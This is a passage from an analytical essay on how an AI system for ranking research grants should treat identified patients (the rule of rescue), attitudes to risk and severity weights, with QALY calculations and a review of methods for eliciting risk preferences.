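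In *The rule of rescue*, McKie and Richardson (2003) offer a related defence, which is that rescues benefit everyone by showing people that they live in a society that values life. For Rescue to match Likely, this reassurance would have to be worth 780 QALYs, or about six minutes of healthy life for each person in the UK. That isn't absurd for a rescue on the scale of Copiapó, but it is far too much for a research grant that hardly anyone will hear about. McKie and Richardson themselves think the defence faces a fairness objection, since being identifiable doesn't seem to be a good reason for better treatment.

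### Whether the rule reaches research

Most research has no identified beneficiaries. Nobody can list the 10,000 people Long shot might cure, and many of them may not be born yet. The rule is poorly suited even to projects that do have a list of patients.

Time is a bigger obstacle than low odds to putting Rescue's 40 patients first. A 30% chance of success could still justify an attempt, just as search parties go out after people lost in the snow even when the chance of finding them is poor. But if Rescue takes five years, either its 40 patients are not in immediate danger or many of them will die before the treatment is ready. The people it eventually saves would then include many who are unknown today.

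Patients' names are also easy to get. Likely's researchers could ask hospitals for a list of people who already have the disease, and an AI with access to patient records could produce one in minutes. The search would not change the patients' needs. If a list were enough to invoke the rule, applicants would attach one.

The rule applies most naturally when treating the patient is also the research. The Citizens Council partly anticipated this, since its list of considerations for exceptional cases includes whether the treatment is likely to lead to research with future medical gains.

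### A treatment made for one infant

In May 2025 American doctors reported such a case. A boy known as KJ was born with CPS1 deficiency, a disease in which the liver can't clear ammonia from the blood. It affects about one person in 1.3 million, according to *Building CRISPR-Based Gene-Editing Platforms for Personalized Medicine*. About half of patients with the form that begins at birth die early, according to *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*. Researchers designed a gene editor to correct the single wrong letter in KJ's DNA and tested it in cells, mice and monkeys. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the plan after a week's review, according to the Oligonucleotide Therapeutics Society.

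KJ received two infusions, at about seven and eight months old. *Advances in CRISPR Base Editing* reports that he could then eat more protein, needed half as much medicine to control his ammonia, and got through viral infections without the dangerous rise in ammonia they could have caused. Nobody yet knows how long the benefit will last, and one patient's improvement is a weak basis for estimating how often such treatments will work.

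KJ's case would probably fail the formal tests, even though it looks like pure rescue. He was on the waiting list for a liver transplant at five months old, so he arguably had an alternative, which would rule him out under PBAC's conditions. NICE excludes medicines designed for one person's genetic profile from its programme for very rare diseases.

KJ's treatment also had value beyond his own case. Researchers can adapt it for other patients by keeping its main components and changing the guide RNA, the short molecule that directs the editor to the right place in the DNA. In November 2025 two senior FDA officials cited his case when they proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for approving individualised treatments, according to Global Genes' *FDA Leadership Unveils New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* (2025). AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene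 Therapies* (2026) explains that the agency's draft guidance, issued on 23 February 2026, covers diseases with too few patients for a randomised trial. Developers must identify the specific abnormality that causes the disease and show that their treatment targets it.

The law firm Foley Hoag notes that under the officials' proposal, success in several patients could support approval of the underlying platform, and developers could then use the accumulated data for treatments aimed at other mutations. It is less clear who would make these treatments. Several companies helped manufacture KJ's treatment, and The Scientist quotes someone involved who couldn't tell from the draft whether the FDA expected that arrangement to continue.

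A funder can include this kind of value in its estimate without any rule of rescue. Suppose that Rescue, if it works, also produces a method that helps later patients. To match Likely's 900 expected QALYs, the method would have to give those patients 2,600 QALYs:

0.3 × (400 + 2,600) = 900

At 10 QALYs each, that is 260 people, and matching Long shot would take about 630. Researchers can argue about whether a method could reach 260 people, but it is hard to see what evidence would settle whether a named patient counts 7.5 times as much as an unnamed one. The funder should count only the patients who benefit because of its grant, leaving out anyone another team would have helped just as early.

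The argument from KJ's case therefore rests largely on the benefits to statistical patients. It gives a funder a reason to prefer rescues that produce a reusable method, but no reason to prefer Rescue if its treatment would help only the 40.

### The price of putting Rescue first

Without a reusable method, the multiplier that Rescue needs depends on whether the funder also weights severity or is cautious about risk.

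| Funder's other settings | Multiplier to match Likely | Multiplier to match Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, no severity weight | 7.5 | 16.7 |
| Risk-neutral, severity weight of 1.7 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| Risk-neutral, severity weight of 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| *r*(*p*) = *p*², no severity weight | 22.5 | 1.1 |

The bottom row shows how badly a fixed multiplier can work. If a designer chose 7.5 for a risk-neutral system and later switched the system to *p*², Rescue would fall far behind Likely and move far ahead of Long shot, even though nobody had changed their mind about identified patients.

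As a rough comparison, NICE in England says it can pay up to ten times its base price for treatments for very rare diseases. That multiple would raise Rescue's score to 1,200, which beats Likely but not Long shot. However, the highest prices are for treatments with very large gains per patient, such as a drug for a fatal childhood brain disease that added more than 30 QALYs, whereas Rescue would add 10. In Charlton's list, a drug with gains of about that size cost roughly £100,000 per QALY. This is three to four times the current standard threshold and would raise Rescue's score to between 340 and 480. That premium also reflects severity and rarity, so the part due to identifiability must be smaller.

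One argument for a higher multiplier is that NICE already accepts losses as large as those from choosing Rescue over Likely, which would lose a funder 7.5 QALYs for each one gained. If the health service can produce a QALY elsewhere for £5,000 to £15,000, as the studies Charlton cites suggest, it loses about 7 to 20 QALYs for each one it buys at £100,000. But this shows only that a public body has accepted such losses, and NICE denies that it did so for the sake of rescue. The £100,000 figure is also partly political, since the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* gives ministers a limited power to set the threshold for very rare diseases.

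### Four ways to build it in

A multiplier is the hardest option to justify, though it is the easiest to program. With a multiplier of 7.5, the system would rank saving one named patient above saving seven equally ill patients without names. The multiplier would also reward applicants for attaching lists of patients, and it would not limit the total cost, because every project that qualifies would get the same boost.

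A reserved budget limits the cost. A funder with £200 million a year could set aside 5%, enough for one project like Rescue, and rank the candidates for that money against each other by expected QALYs. It would give up 780 expected QALYs a year if the money would otherwise have funded another project like Likely, or 1,880 if it would have funded another like Long shot. NICE doesn't limit how many treatments can enter its programme, so it can't know the cost in advance. The funder should be able to return unspent money to the main budget, or it will pay for weak rescues in years without good ones. A reserve doesn't remove Verweij's timing problem, because a patient identified just after the money runs out gets nothing.

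The AI could also refer possible rescues to people. Western Australia already does something similar for treatment. *Rule of Rescue advice for hospitals*, from the state's medicines advisers (WATAG), adapts PBAC's four conditions to requests for individual patients and includes severe loss of function as well as early death. This fits Cookson and colleagues' view that exceptions belong in decisions about identified individuals. It also best suits a case like KJ's, which no annual funding round could have handled in time. However, people who read about a particular child may forget the patients they never see. The AI can reduce that danger by first ranking every project with no extra weight for rescue, then telling the panel how many expected QALYs it would give up by moving one to the top. PBAC follows the same order, considering rescue only after cost-effectiveness.

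Giving identified patients no extra priority is a reasonable default for most research, because a severity weight already covers most of what makes rescue compelling, and the arguments for favouring people just because they are identifiable are weak. But the funder has to follow this policy in practice. If it says that being identifiable doesn't count while its staff quietly move appealing cases up the list, it will have the same gap between principle and practice that Charlton found at NICE. The AI may also give weight to a moving story in a proposal even though nobody told it to.

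A research funder would probably do best to leave a rescue factor out of the score, refer the few projects that could treat identified patients in time to humans, and keep a small reserve to pay for those projects. Rescue would qualify for referral only if its researchers could show that most of the 40 patients would live long enough to receive the treatment.

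## Deciding whose risk attitude the system should follow

Somebody has to choose the attitude to risk, *k*, the rule for unknown odds, the severity weight and the size of any rescue reserve. If nobody chooses them deliberately, the system will use the designer's defaults. The value of *k* is the hardest to assign, partly because one person may want different rankings depending on how many decisions they are responsible for.

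### One decision or a hundred

The philosopher Johanna Thoma regards an AI that makes decisions people used to make as a moral proxy for some human being. It is often unclear for whom, and Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. A self-driving car might act for its owner, who would otherwise have been driving, or for the manufacturer or regulator, who controls how thousands of cars behave. Whom the AI acts for affects what it ought to do, as well as who might be blamed after an accident.

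Thoma's main example is a rescue centre that can send a team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. If a designer had to set a single policy for a hundred independent choices like this, always choosing certainty would save 100 people. Always gambling would save 150 on average, with a chance below 0.5% of saving fewer than 100, so insisting on certainty looks unreasonable in this case.

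An AI that acts for individual users should therefore be able to act cautiously, perhaps through a setting each user can adjust. An AI that acts for whoever controls the whole series of choices should be risk-neutral in each one. Designers usually build a system to maximise the expected value of its objective, so in Thoma's view they have already sided with whoever controls the series, mostly without discussing it.

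Cautious proxies will almost certainly save fewer people in total than risk-neutral ones. But risk-neutral proxies will often save nobody when they could have saved someone, and the user will have to live with a choice they would never have made. Designers can't avoid this problem by saying everyone shares responsibility, because they have to decide whether to treat the decision as one choice or many before they can program the proxies.

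The argument from repetition also works only if the gamble has a large advantage or is repeated very many times. To show how reasonable caution can be in a single case, Thoma lowers the chance of saving three people to 34%, so that the gamble saves 1.02 people on average. Over a hundred such choices, always gambling would have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than always taking the certain option. It would take nearly 14,000 choices to reduce that chance to 5%.

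A research funder makes each grant and also controls the series. By Thoma's reasoning, it should consider the series as a whole, but the series is short and the results are very skewed. A hundred long shots have a 13% chance of producing nothing, in which case a hundred likely projects would have done better. The chance that the long shots do worse than the likely projects falls below 1% only at about 800 grants, which would cost £8 billion. If the long shots all depend on one delivery method with a 10% chance of working, no number of grants will bring the chance of total failure below 90%. A company that supplies its system to 80 funders might oversee 800 grants, but errors in its model would affect them all, so they wouldn't be the independent gambles that the argument requires.

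A funder who looks at the whole series has much less reason to penalise each long shot separately. But the budget as a whole still carries risk, and reasonable people can disagree about how much risk to accept, so the funder doesn't have to be risk-neutral.

### A representative or a tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two relationships between an AI and its user. A proxy agent represents its user, as an executor or a press officer does, and should copy the user's risk attitude as closely as possible. Unlike Thoma's moral proxy, which might act for a designer, this kind of proxy always acts for the user. An off-the-shelf tool exists to produce good results, and its developer sets or tightly limits its risk attitude.

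The proposed tool is modelled on a pension plan with a few ready-made portfolios. In one American broker's illustration, a conservative portfolio would have turned $10,000 into about $390,000 between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%. An aggressive one would have reached about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. Savers use figures like these to choose a portfolio, and the broker doesn't offer one made up entirely of shares. A research system could offer a similar menu, showing the average QALYs for each setting and the chance that it would produce almost nothing from the whole budget.

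The choice between the two models depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. If the client is cautious only as a way of having enough money, they have lost nothing. If they also mind being exposed to risk, the adviser has harmed them even though the bet paid off. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma 2022) argues that the case for deferring to someone's risk attitude is good if they care about risk for its own sake, but doubtful if their caution is only a means to other ends. If someone habitually takes the left-hand one of two identical lettuces, a friend shopping for them does them no wrong by taking the other. Caution might be a habit of this kind, or it might be an important part of someone's character.

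A funder's caution is mostly a way of making decisions rather than a feeling, because an organisation feels no dread while it waits for results. Its staff may feel dread, but patients could fairly object to losing a treatment to spare the staff that feeling. If an AI should defer to a funder, it must be because the funder has the authority to decide.

The tool model gives the designer more power and more duties. Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers owe users the same care that manufacturers owe customers. A developer who doesn't test how a system behaves under different risk attitudes is negligent, and one who knows that an attitude is dangerous and releases the system anyway is reckless. By that standard, a designer who adopts *p*² without noticing that it almost never recommends a single long shot is negligent, even if the setting looks safe.

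Developers also have duties to people who never use their products. A few companies' models may come to make choices that millions of people used to make separately. Voters can remove a president they think takes too many risks, but they can't remove a model.

Asking a person to approve the result doesn't fulfil these duties. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The car alerted its test driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, yet prosecutors charged only the driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that approval counts only if people have enough time and information to judge what they are approving. A programme officer who receives a ranking of 70 proposals an hour before a board meeting probably doesn't have enough time to judge it.

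Clatterbuck and colleagues also think that developers' own attitudes to risk deserve some weight, because developers share the blame when things go wrong. OpenAI funded their work, and this conclusion suits developers. Sharing the blame gives a company a good reason to refuse to build a reckless system, but a software company's fear of bad publicity doesn't justify scoring a health funder's long shots lower.

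### Who has a claim

Scientists have the strongest claim to estimate a project's odds, because they know whether a 2% chance of success is realistic. But they have a weak claim to decide how much risk to take, since they want money for their own fields and a failed project can damage their careers. A funder can deal with the danger to careers directly, for example by giving credit for a clear negative result.

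Taxpayers supply a public funder's money, but each has only about 33p at stake in a £10 million grant, so their caution about their own finances is nearly irrelevant. They do have a claim to influence what the money is for, and they exercise it through elected representatives. Parliament, for example, allowed ARIA to favour research with a high risk of failure. Donors to a charity have a similar claim to see it keep to its announced mission.

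Patients have the most at stake, which is a reason to follow their attitude to risk. However, Thoma distinguishes between deciding on someone's behalf, as a relative does when a patient is unconscious, and making a policy choice that was never the patient's to make. Choosing which projects to fund is a policy choice, so the duty to defer to patients may be weaker.

It is also unclear what deferring to patients would involve. Mogensen (*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, 2022) gives an example with two people who both follow *r*(*p*) = *p*². Each can have a welfare of 5 for certain, or a coin toss can give one 11 and the other 0. Each values the toss at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75, so both would refuse it. But the toss is certain to produce a total of 11 instead of 10, so a decision-maker who applies the same cautious rule to the total will choose it. Mogensen argues that this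 choice can't count as respecting their attitudes, since it overrules both of them.

The conflict is reversed for the two research projects. If each cure adds 10 QALYs, as before, Long shot could help 10,000 people and Likely 100. If those people will come from a million who all follow *p*² and don't know which disease they will get, each person has a 0.02% chance of benefiting from Long shot and a 0.009% chance of benefiting from Likely.

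| How the system uses people's caution | Long shot | Likely | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person judges their own prospects | 0.0002² × 10 | 0.00009² × 10 | Long shot, by almost 5 to 1 |
| The system judges the total | 0.02² × 100,000 | 0.9² × 1,000 | Likely, by about 20 to 1 |

Each of the million cautious people would choose Long shot for themselves, but a system that learned their level of caution and applied it to the total would choose Likely on their behalf. Evidence that patients are careful about their own treatment is therefore no reason to penalise Long shot. A funder that wants patients' guidance has to ask them how they would like it to choose between projects.

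Consulting the people affected becomes harder still if some of them may never exist. Mogensen argues that a person's expected welfare is undefined if they are missing from some of the possible outcomes. One fix is to score each possible population separately and then combine the scores. In Mogensen's example, this method lowers an option's score from 6.67 to 4.55 just because one outcome contains an extra person with a life worth living. The problem hardly matters for a treatment due in five years, since nearly all its patients are already alive. But if research might produce benefits in a century, the funder can't rely on the attitudes of the people it hopes to help.

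The funder has the best overall claim. It has the authority to spend the money, answers to the people who supplied it, and can see the whole budget. But its officials have interests of their own. The philosopher Luc Bovens, whom Thoma discusses, thinks a decision-maker may reasonably be more cautious for other people than they would be for themselves, because they can't accept very bad outcomes happening "on my watch". That might be fair for a doctor, but at a funding agency it looks more like a bias, because officials are blamed for visible failures, while nobody can identify the patients whom a rejected project would have cured.

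Good intentions may not be enough to correct this. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found little relation between what people predict others would choose and what they choose on others' behalf. When deciding for others, people became more cautious in some settings and bolder in others.

### Deferring to the funder or fixing the attitude

If several attitudes to risk are reasonable, a designer who builds one into the system has no better claim to be right than the funder, and is making a decision that belongs to someone else. Thoma connects this with the liberal idea that the state should stay neutral between different views of a good life. The funder also needs to trust the system. If the shortlists are consistently bolder or more timid than the funder wants, it will abandon the system or quietly override it, and then nobody will know what attitude to risk its final decisions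 reflect.

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, distinguishes between choices for oneself and choices for others, and argues that anyone choosing for others should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare. A designer who agreed would fix *k* at 1 and give the funder no setting to change it. But many philosophers, including Buchak, reject Snowden's conclusion, and a funder that disagrees has no reason to accept a software company's answer.

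Another argument for fixing the attitude is that people's caution can defeat their own aims. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of savers who choose the safest option for every investment and almost certainly end up with much less for retirement. These savers apply their caution to each investment instead of to the pension as a whole, and a funder that penalises each grant separately makes the same mistake. But a system can correct this by scoring the whole budget, without changing how cautious the funder is.

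A fixed attitude to risk also treats applicants consistently and stops a funder from changing its attitude to rescue a favourite project. The funder could get both benefits by publishing its own attitude before it invites proposals. Imposing one attitude on every funder would also mean that a project one funder thinks too risky or too dull could not get funding elsewhere.

The strongest argument for giving the designer some control is that a funder's choices can harm patients who have no say in them. A funder could pick a risk attitude that nobody would defend to those patients. This justifies limits on the funder's choice, but it doesn't show that the designer should make the choice.

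### Whether to be cautious when in doubt

A system needs a default attitude to risk for when nobody has chosen one. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) proposes a principle for people who must choose on behalf of others. If they know the other person's attitude to risk, they should use it. If not, they should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude, so that nobody can complain of a risk they would have refused. Buchak's example is a carpool driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if everyone would have preferred to leave without fixing them.

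Buchak suggests, very tentatively, that the limit of reasonable caution is close to caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible results as about the better half. That makes *r*(0.5) equal to 1/6. If the funder uses the formula *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ, *k* is then about 2.6. Applied to one grant at a time, it moves Long shot from first place to last and leaves the other three in the same order:

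| Project | Risk-neutral score | Score at Buchak's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 900 | 762 |
| Severe disease | 600 | 200 |
| Rescue | 120 | 18 |
| Long shot | 2,000 | 4 |

Long shot would have to promise nearly 19 million QALYs to match Likely.

Buchak admits she doesn't know why people may complain about too much risk but not about too much caution. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that this difference exists. A cautious default protects people from losses but can also deprive them of gains. Treating the losses as more important already assumes a strong aversion to risk, so it can't persuade anyone who doesn't share that aversion.

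This objection is especially strong for research. Passengers without seat belts could end up much worse off than if they had stayed at home, but if Long shot fails, the people with its disease are no worse off than if nobody had tried. The money is gone, and about 100 people have missed the treatment that Likely would probably have produced. But if the funder chooses Likely, it may deprive 10,000 people of a cure. They could complain that the funder was too cautious, and it would be a poor answer to say that caution is always beyond criticism.

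Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, goes further and argues that it is sometimes permissible to take a risk for someone even when a safer option has the higher expected value. Hecht finds this easier to justify when the people involved are vulnerable and have only bad options, as patients with an untreatable disease often do. Jonker, whom Thoma also cites, thinks vulnerability is instead an especially strong reason for caution when people's attitudes are unknown. Jonker's view is more convincing for gambles that could make vulnerable people worse off, such as a trial of a drug with dangerous side effects. Caution is a sensible default for such research, but most failed grants don't hurt anyone in that way.

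Buchak's own theory also makes the cautious default less restrictive for funders that make many grants. Buchak thinks people should judge whole series of choices instead of each choice in isolation, and notes that differences in risk attitude matter much less when a gamble is repeated. Even at the limit of reasonable caution, a hundred independent long shots judged together outscore a hundred likely projects, by about 102,000 to 88,000. For a large funder with independent projects, whether the system applies its caution to the whole budget or to each grant may therefore matter more than exactly how cautious it is. A small funder that makes one grant a year can't spread its risk this way, so the cautious default would nearly always rule out long shots for it.

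### Sharing the decision

Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven ways to divide control over the system's risk attitude, from deferring completely to the user to having the developer fix one attitude for every user and purpose. Several options in between suit a research funder badly. One starts with a default and gradually adapts to the user, but adapting to a funder's past decisions could teach the system the bias the funder hoped to escape. Another gives users the typical attitude of people like them, which would push an unusual funder such as ARIA towards the habits of ordinary ones. A menu of fixed attitudes is easier to understand, though it may not include the one the funder wants.

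The most promising arrangement is to let the funder choose the system's risk attitude from a range that excludes those the designer considers extreme. The system then shows how that choice affects its recommendations.

The range of *k* needs a limit at both ends. On the cautious side, if the system scores grants one at a time, a designer might exclude any *k* above about 2, because Rescue then beats Long shot despite having only about a seventeenth of its expected benefit. On the bold side, a funder with a mandate like ARIA's needs to be able to set *k* below 1. At *k* = 0.8, Long shot scores about 4,400 and Likely about 920. But a proposal with a one-in-a-million chance of 100 million QALYs, an expected benefit of only 100 QALYs, would score nearly 1,600 and also beat Likely. The designer could therefore restrict bold settings to projects whose estimated odds are supported by evidence. These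 limits are value judgements too, so the designer should publish them and give the funder a way to challenge them.

If officials can adjust *k* while looking at the current proposals, they can keep adjusting it until their favourite comes first. The system could instead show them how each setting would have ranked a previous year's proposals, or a set of invented ones, and then lock their chosen setting before the new round opens. With the five projects, for example, it could show that Long shot ranks above Likely only when *k* is below 1.21. After the round, it could report which grants would have changed under a slightly different setting, so that the board knows which decisions depended on its attitude to risk.

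The system should also have no default value of *k*. A busy funder would probably keep the default, and the designer would then have made the choice. Requiring the board to choose a value before the system produces a ranking is a small nuisance, but it ensures that someone with authority has made the decision.

### Different people for different settings

The funder's claim to set its attitude to risk doesn't automatically extend to the other settings.

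Handling unknown odds is partly a technical matter. Scientists should supply the range of probabilities, and the designer should report how noisy the model's estimates are. The designer can also exclude rules that would harm any funder, such as the strict worst-case rule, which would make the funder refuse every pilot that costs anything. The funder should decide how much to penalise the remaining uncertainty.

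Severity weights concern fairness between patients, so the public has a stronger claim to set them than any one funder. A research funder also has a practical reason to use the national health system's weights. If an English funder used Norway's top weight of 3.0, the funder might pay to develop treatments that NICE, whose top weight is 1.7, would later reject. A charity for people with a particular disease has more freedom to set its own weights, because its donors have already chosen whom to help.

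The settings for severity and risk may not be independent. In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) argues for a tight connection between taking risks for another person and distributing benefits among people. If that is right, a funder that gives great priority to the worst off but is bold about risk will have to explain the difference. It might be able to do so by pointing out that a failed grant usually leaves patients no worse off, while ignoring severity can leave the sickest people without help. The connection is disputed for now, so a system should keep the two settings separate and show the funder both.

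The funder's board should set the size of the rescue reserve once a year, before it knows of any particular patient, because a board that has just read about a dying child will find it hard to refuse more money. Clinicians and a small panel can then decide which cases the reserve should pay for, since they can judge whether a treatment would arrive in time. The designer only has to make sure the system refers possible cases to them quickly.

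## Eliciting risk attitudes from people

A board that has to choose its own *k* before a funding round will rarely have a number in mind, so somebody has to find out what its members think by asking questions, offering choices or looking at what they have done before. Economists and psychologists call this elicitation and have practised it for decades, mostly with small sums of money. Their methods often give different answers for the same person.

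### Lotteries, questionnaires and behaviour

The usual tool in economics is the price list, a series of choices between a safer and a riskier option. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a well-known one that Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002. The safe option pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, both have a 10% chance of paying the higher amount, and that chance rises by 10 percentage points with each row. A risk-neutral person switches to the risky option in the fifth row, the first where its average payment is higher. Depending on the version, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse, meaning they switched later, and only 6% to 15% were risk-seeking.

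A price list can also keep one gamble fixed and raise a sure payment row by row. The point where a person switches to the sure payment gives the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount they find as good as the gamble.

Long lists are tiring, and the order of the rows can influence the answers. Some researchers therefore show one pair of lotteries at a time, which is easier to follow but requires a statistical model to estimate risk attitudes from the choices. Others ask a single question. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked Germans to imagine winning €100,000 and decide how much to invest in an asset that was equally likely to double or halve in value.

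With self-report, people describe their own attitudes to risk without being given odds or prizes. In the same project, about 22,000 people rated their general willingness to take risks on a scale from 0 to 10.

Observed behaviour has the advantage that the stakes are real. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues examined employees' decisions about five kinds of workplace insurance and one pension investment. At most 30% of the employees made choices that might fit a single attitude to risk across all six. Behaviour is also hard to interpret, because someone who buys generous health cover may be cautious or may expect to fall ill. A funder's past grants could likewise reflect its attitude to risk or its expectations about the projects.

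In the standard gamble, one of three methods health economists use, a person chooses between living with an illness and taking a treatment that brings either full health or immediate death. If the person finds the two options equally good when the chance of full health is 61%, the illness gets a quality-of-life score of 0.61. A cautious person will insist on better odds before risking death, and so will give the same illness a higher score. The score therefore depends on both how bad the illness is and how the person feels about risk.

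In a person trade-off, respondents judge benefits to other people. They say how many patients a programme would have to cure of one illness to be as good as curing 100 patients of another. The usual version involves no risk, but it puts the respondent in roughly the funder's position.

A discrete choice experiment describes each option by several features, such as average survival, spread, side effects and cost, and asks people to choose repeatedly. The researcher then finds the weights that best explain the choices. In a simple version with two features, each option has a score *V*:

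*V* = *a* × average benefit + *b* × spread

P(choosing option *i*) = *e*^(*V*ᵢ) ÷ (sum of *e*^*V* over all the options)

A negative *b* means people dislike spread. The method can separate risk from other considerations only if the researcher has included the features people care about.

### How well the answers agree

Lottery tasks agree poorly with each other. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin. Some measures were tasks with lotteries or games, some were questionnaires about attitudes, and some asked how often people smoked, gambled or did other risky things.

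| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One task with another | 0.08 |
| Tasks with self-reported attitudes | 0.06 |
| Tasks with risky activities | 0.03 |
| One self-reported attitude with another | 0.20 |
| Self-reported attitudes with risky activities | 0.13 |

When the team ranked the participants on every task and averaged each person's ranks, the averages looked almost as if the tasks had ranked people at random. Self-reports were also more stable. Among 109 people who repeated the measures six months later, the average correlation between old and new answers was 0.68 for self-reports and 0.46 for tasks. For a general factor, which captures what the measures have in common, the correlation was 0.85.

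The largest review of this evidence is less encouraging about self-reports. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. Reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, was 0.61 for self-reported attitudes and 0.25 for tasks. But the average correlation between different types of measure was about 0.1 or less. Low reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. The measures seem to capture partly different things, so asking more questions of the same kind probably won't make them agree.

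Self-reports do better than lotteries, but a correlation of 0.13 with risky activities is still very low. People also reported those activities themselves, so anyone who likes to seem daring could have inflated both answers. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, a 2026 study with Swedish questions, found that general risk preference was a poor predictor of how often people take risks. It also asked separately about attraction to risk in recreation, health, careers, money, safety and social life. In Dohmen's survey, people's answers for different areas of life had correlations of about 0.5, so someone can be bold with investments and careful on the road.

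Advice is closer to what a ranking system provides. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) found in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* that questionnaires also predicted which advice people preferred from a chatbot, while lotteries did not.

Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend starting with the general 0-to-10 question and sorting users into broad classes, from extreme caution to extreme boldness. The AI then uses behaviour typical of each class as its default. For example, an AI travel assistant might send the most cautious users to the airport six hours before an international flight and the boldest one hour before. As it learns more, it can adjust the defaults in one area of life without changing them in others.

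This works less well for a research funder. A board member who answers 7 hasn't indicated whether *k* should be 1.1 or 1.5, and the ranking of the five projects differs between those values. The question is also about the member's own life, and a keen mountaineer may want a public agency to be careful. A board could instead ask its members to rate, from 0 to 10, how willing the agency should be to back research that will probably fail. That would at least show whether members broadly agree, though nobody knows how reliable the answers would be.

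Most of the reliability research examines whether a test ranks people in the same order twice. A funder needs to know how cautious people are, and that changes with the stakes. Holt and Laury found that participants were more cautious with real money than with imaginary money, and that larger real payments made them more cautious still. Raising the imaginary payments made little difference. A board can avoid purely imaginary choices by agreeing beforehand that its answers will set *k* for the next round.

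### One answer, two rankings

Suppose the chair of the funder's board says that an even chance of 1,000 QALYs is as good as a sure 421. If every QALY counts equally, the answer means that *r*(0.5) = 0.421. A designer who assumes the power function *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ can then solve for *k*:

*k* = ln 0.421 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 1.25

With this value Likely scores 877 and Long shot about 755, so the system recommends Likely.

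A different function fits the chair's answer just as well. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, holds that people give small chances too much weight and large chances too little. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed this weighting function:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*γ* ÷ [*p*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*]^(1/*γ*)

From experiments with money they estimated *γ* at 0.61 for gains. With that value *w*(0.5) is also 0.421. But a 2% chance gets a weight of 0.081, about four times its size, and a 90% chance gets only 0.712. Here are the scores under both functions, again counting every QALY equally:

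| Project | Chance of success | Power function | Tversky and Kahneman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 2% | 755 | 8,110 |
| Likely | 90% | 877 | 712 |
| Severe disease | 50% | 505 | 505 |
| Rescue | 30% | 89 | 127 |

The functions agree on Severe disease because it has a 50% chance of success, the same chance the chair was asked about. They differ on Long shot by a factor of more than ten. The chair has said nothing about a 2% chance, so the designer's choice of formula decides the ranking. A more exact answer wouldn't help, and neither would asking about 50% chances of 2,000 or 10,000 QALYs.

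Elicitation questions therefore have to use probabilities close to those of the real projects. An adapted person trade-off can do this directly:

*One project has a 90% chance of helping 100 patients. Another has a 2% chance of helping a larger number of patients, each by the same amount. How large would that number have to be for the projects to be equally good?*

A risk-neutral person would say 4,500. The power function implies about 11,600, and Tversky and Kahneman's function implies about 880. If every patient gains 10 QALYs, Long shot would help 10,000, so anyone who gives a lower number prefers Long shot to Likely. The question also avoids offering a sure result, because no research project can guarantee one and the Allais choices show that people give extra weight to certainty.

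The chair's answer may still contain a mistake. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether people weight small chances differently on purpose or just reason badly about them. To check, the designer can rephrase the question, telling the chair that 98 out of 100 such projects would help nobody. The designer can also explain what the answer implies. If the chair said 880, for example, the designer could explain that this means treating a 2% chance as if it were about 8%, and ask whether the chair intended that. If the implication shocks the chair, they should be free to change the answer. Otherwise, the system can use the answer as an expression of the chair's attitude to risk.

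The designer should repeat the exercise at several probabilities, such as 1%, 5%, 30% and 90%, because next year's proposals will have different odds. If no single *k* fits the answers, the system can store a separate value of *r* for each probability and draw a smooth curve between them. It shouldn't extend the curve far below the smallest probability people were asked about. Under Tversky and Kahneman's function, a one-in-a-million chance of 100 million QALYs would score about 22,000, more than any of the five projects.

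### Gambles with one's own survival

Some patients prefer long shots. In *How Cancer Patients Value Hope*, Lakdawalla, Romley and colleagues (2012) asked cancer patients to choose between "safe bets" and "hopeful gambles", which had similar average survival but a better chance of a large gain. According to The Oncology Nurse's *Risky Oncology Treatments With Larger Rewards Preferred by Patients*, the safe treatment gave 18 months of life, while the gamble gave equal chances of living substantially longer and of no extra survival at all. Of the 150 patients, 77% preferred the gamble.

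Lakdawalla and colleagues concluded that health systems should add a value for hope or accept higher prices for end-of-life treatments. Two of the co-authors worked for the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, which co-sponsored the journal issue (Medical Xpress, 2012). Makers of expensive cancer drugs stand to gain from the paper's conclusion, so independent replication matters.

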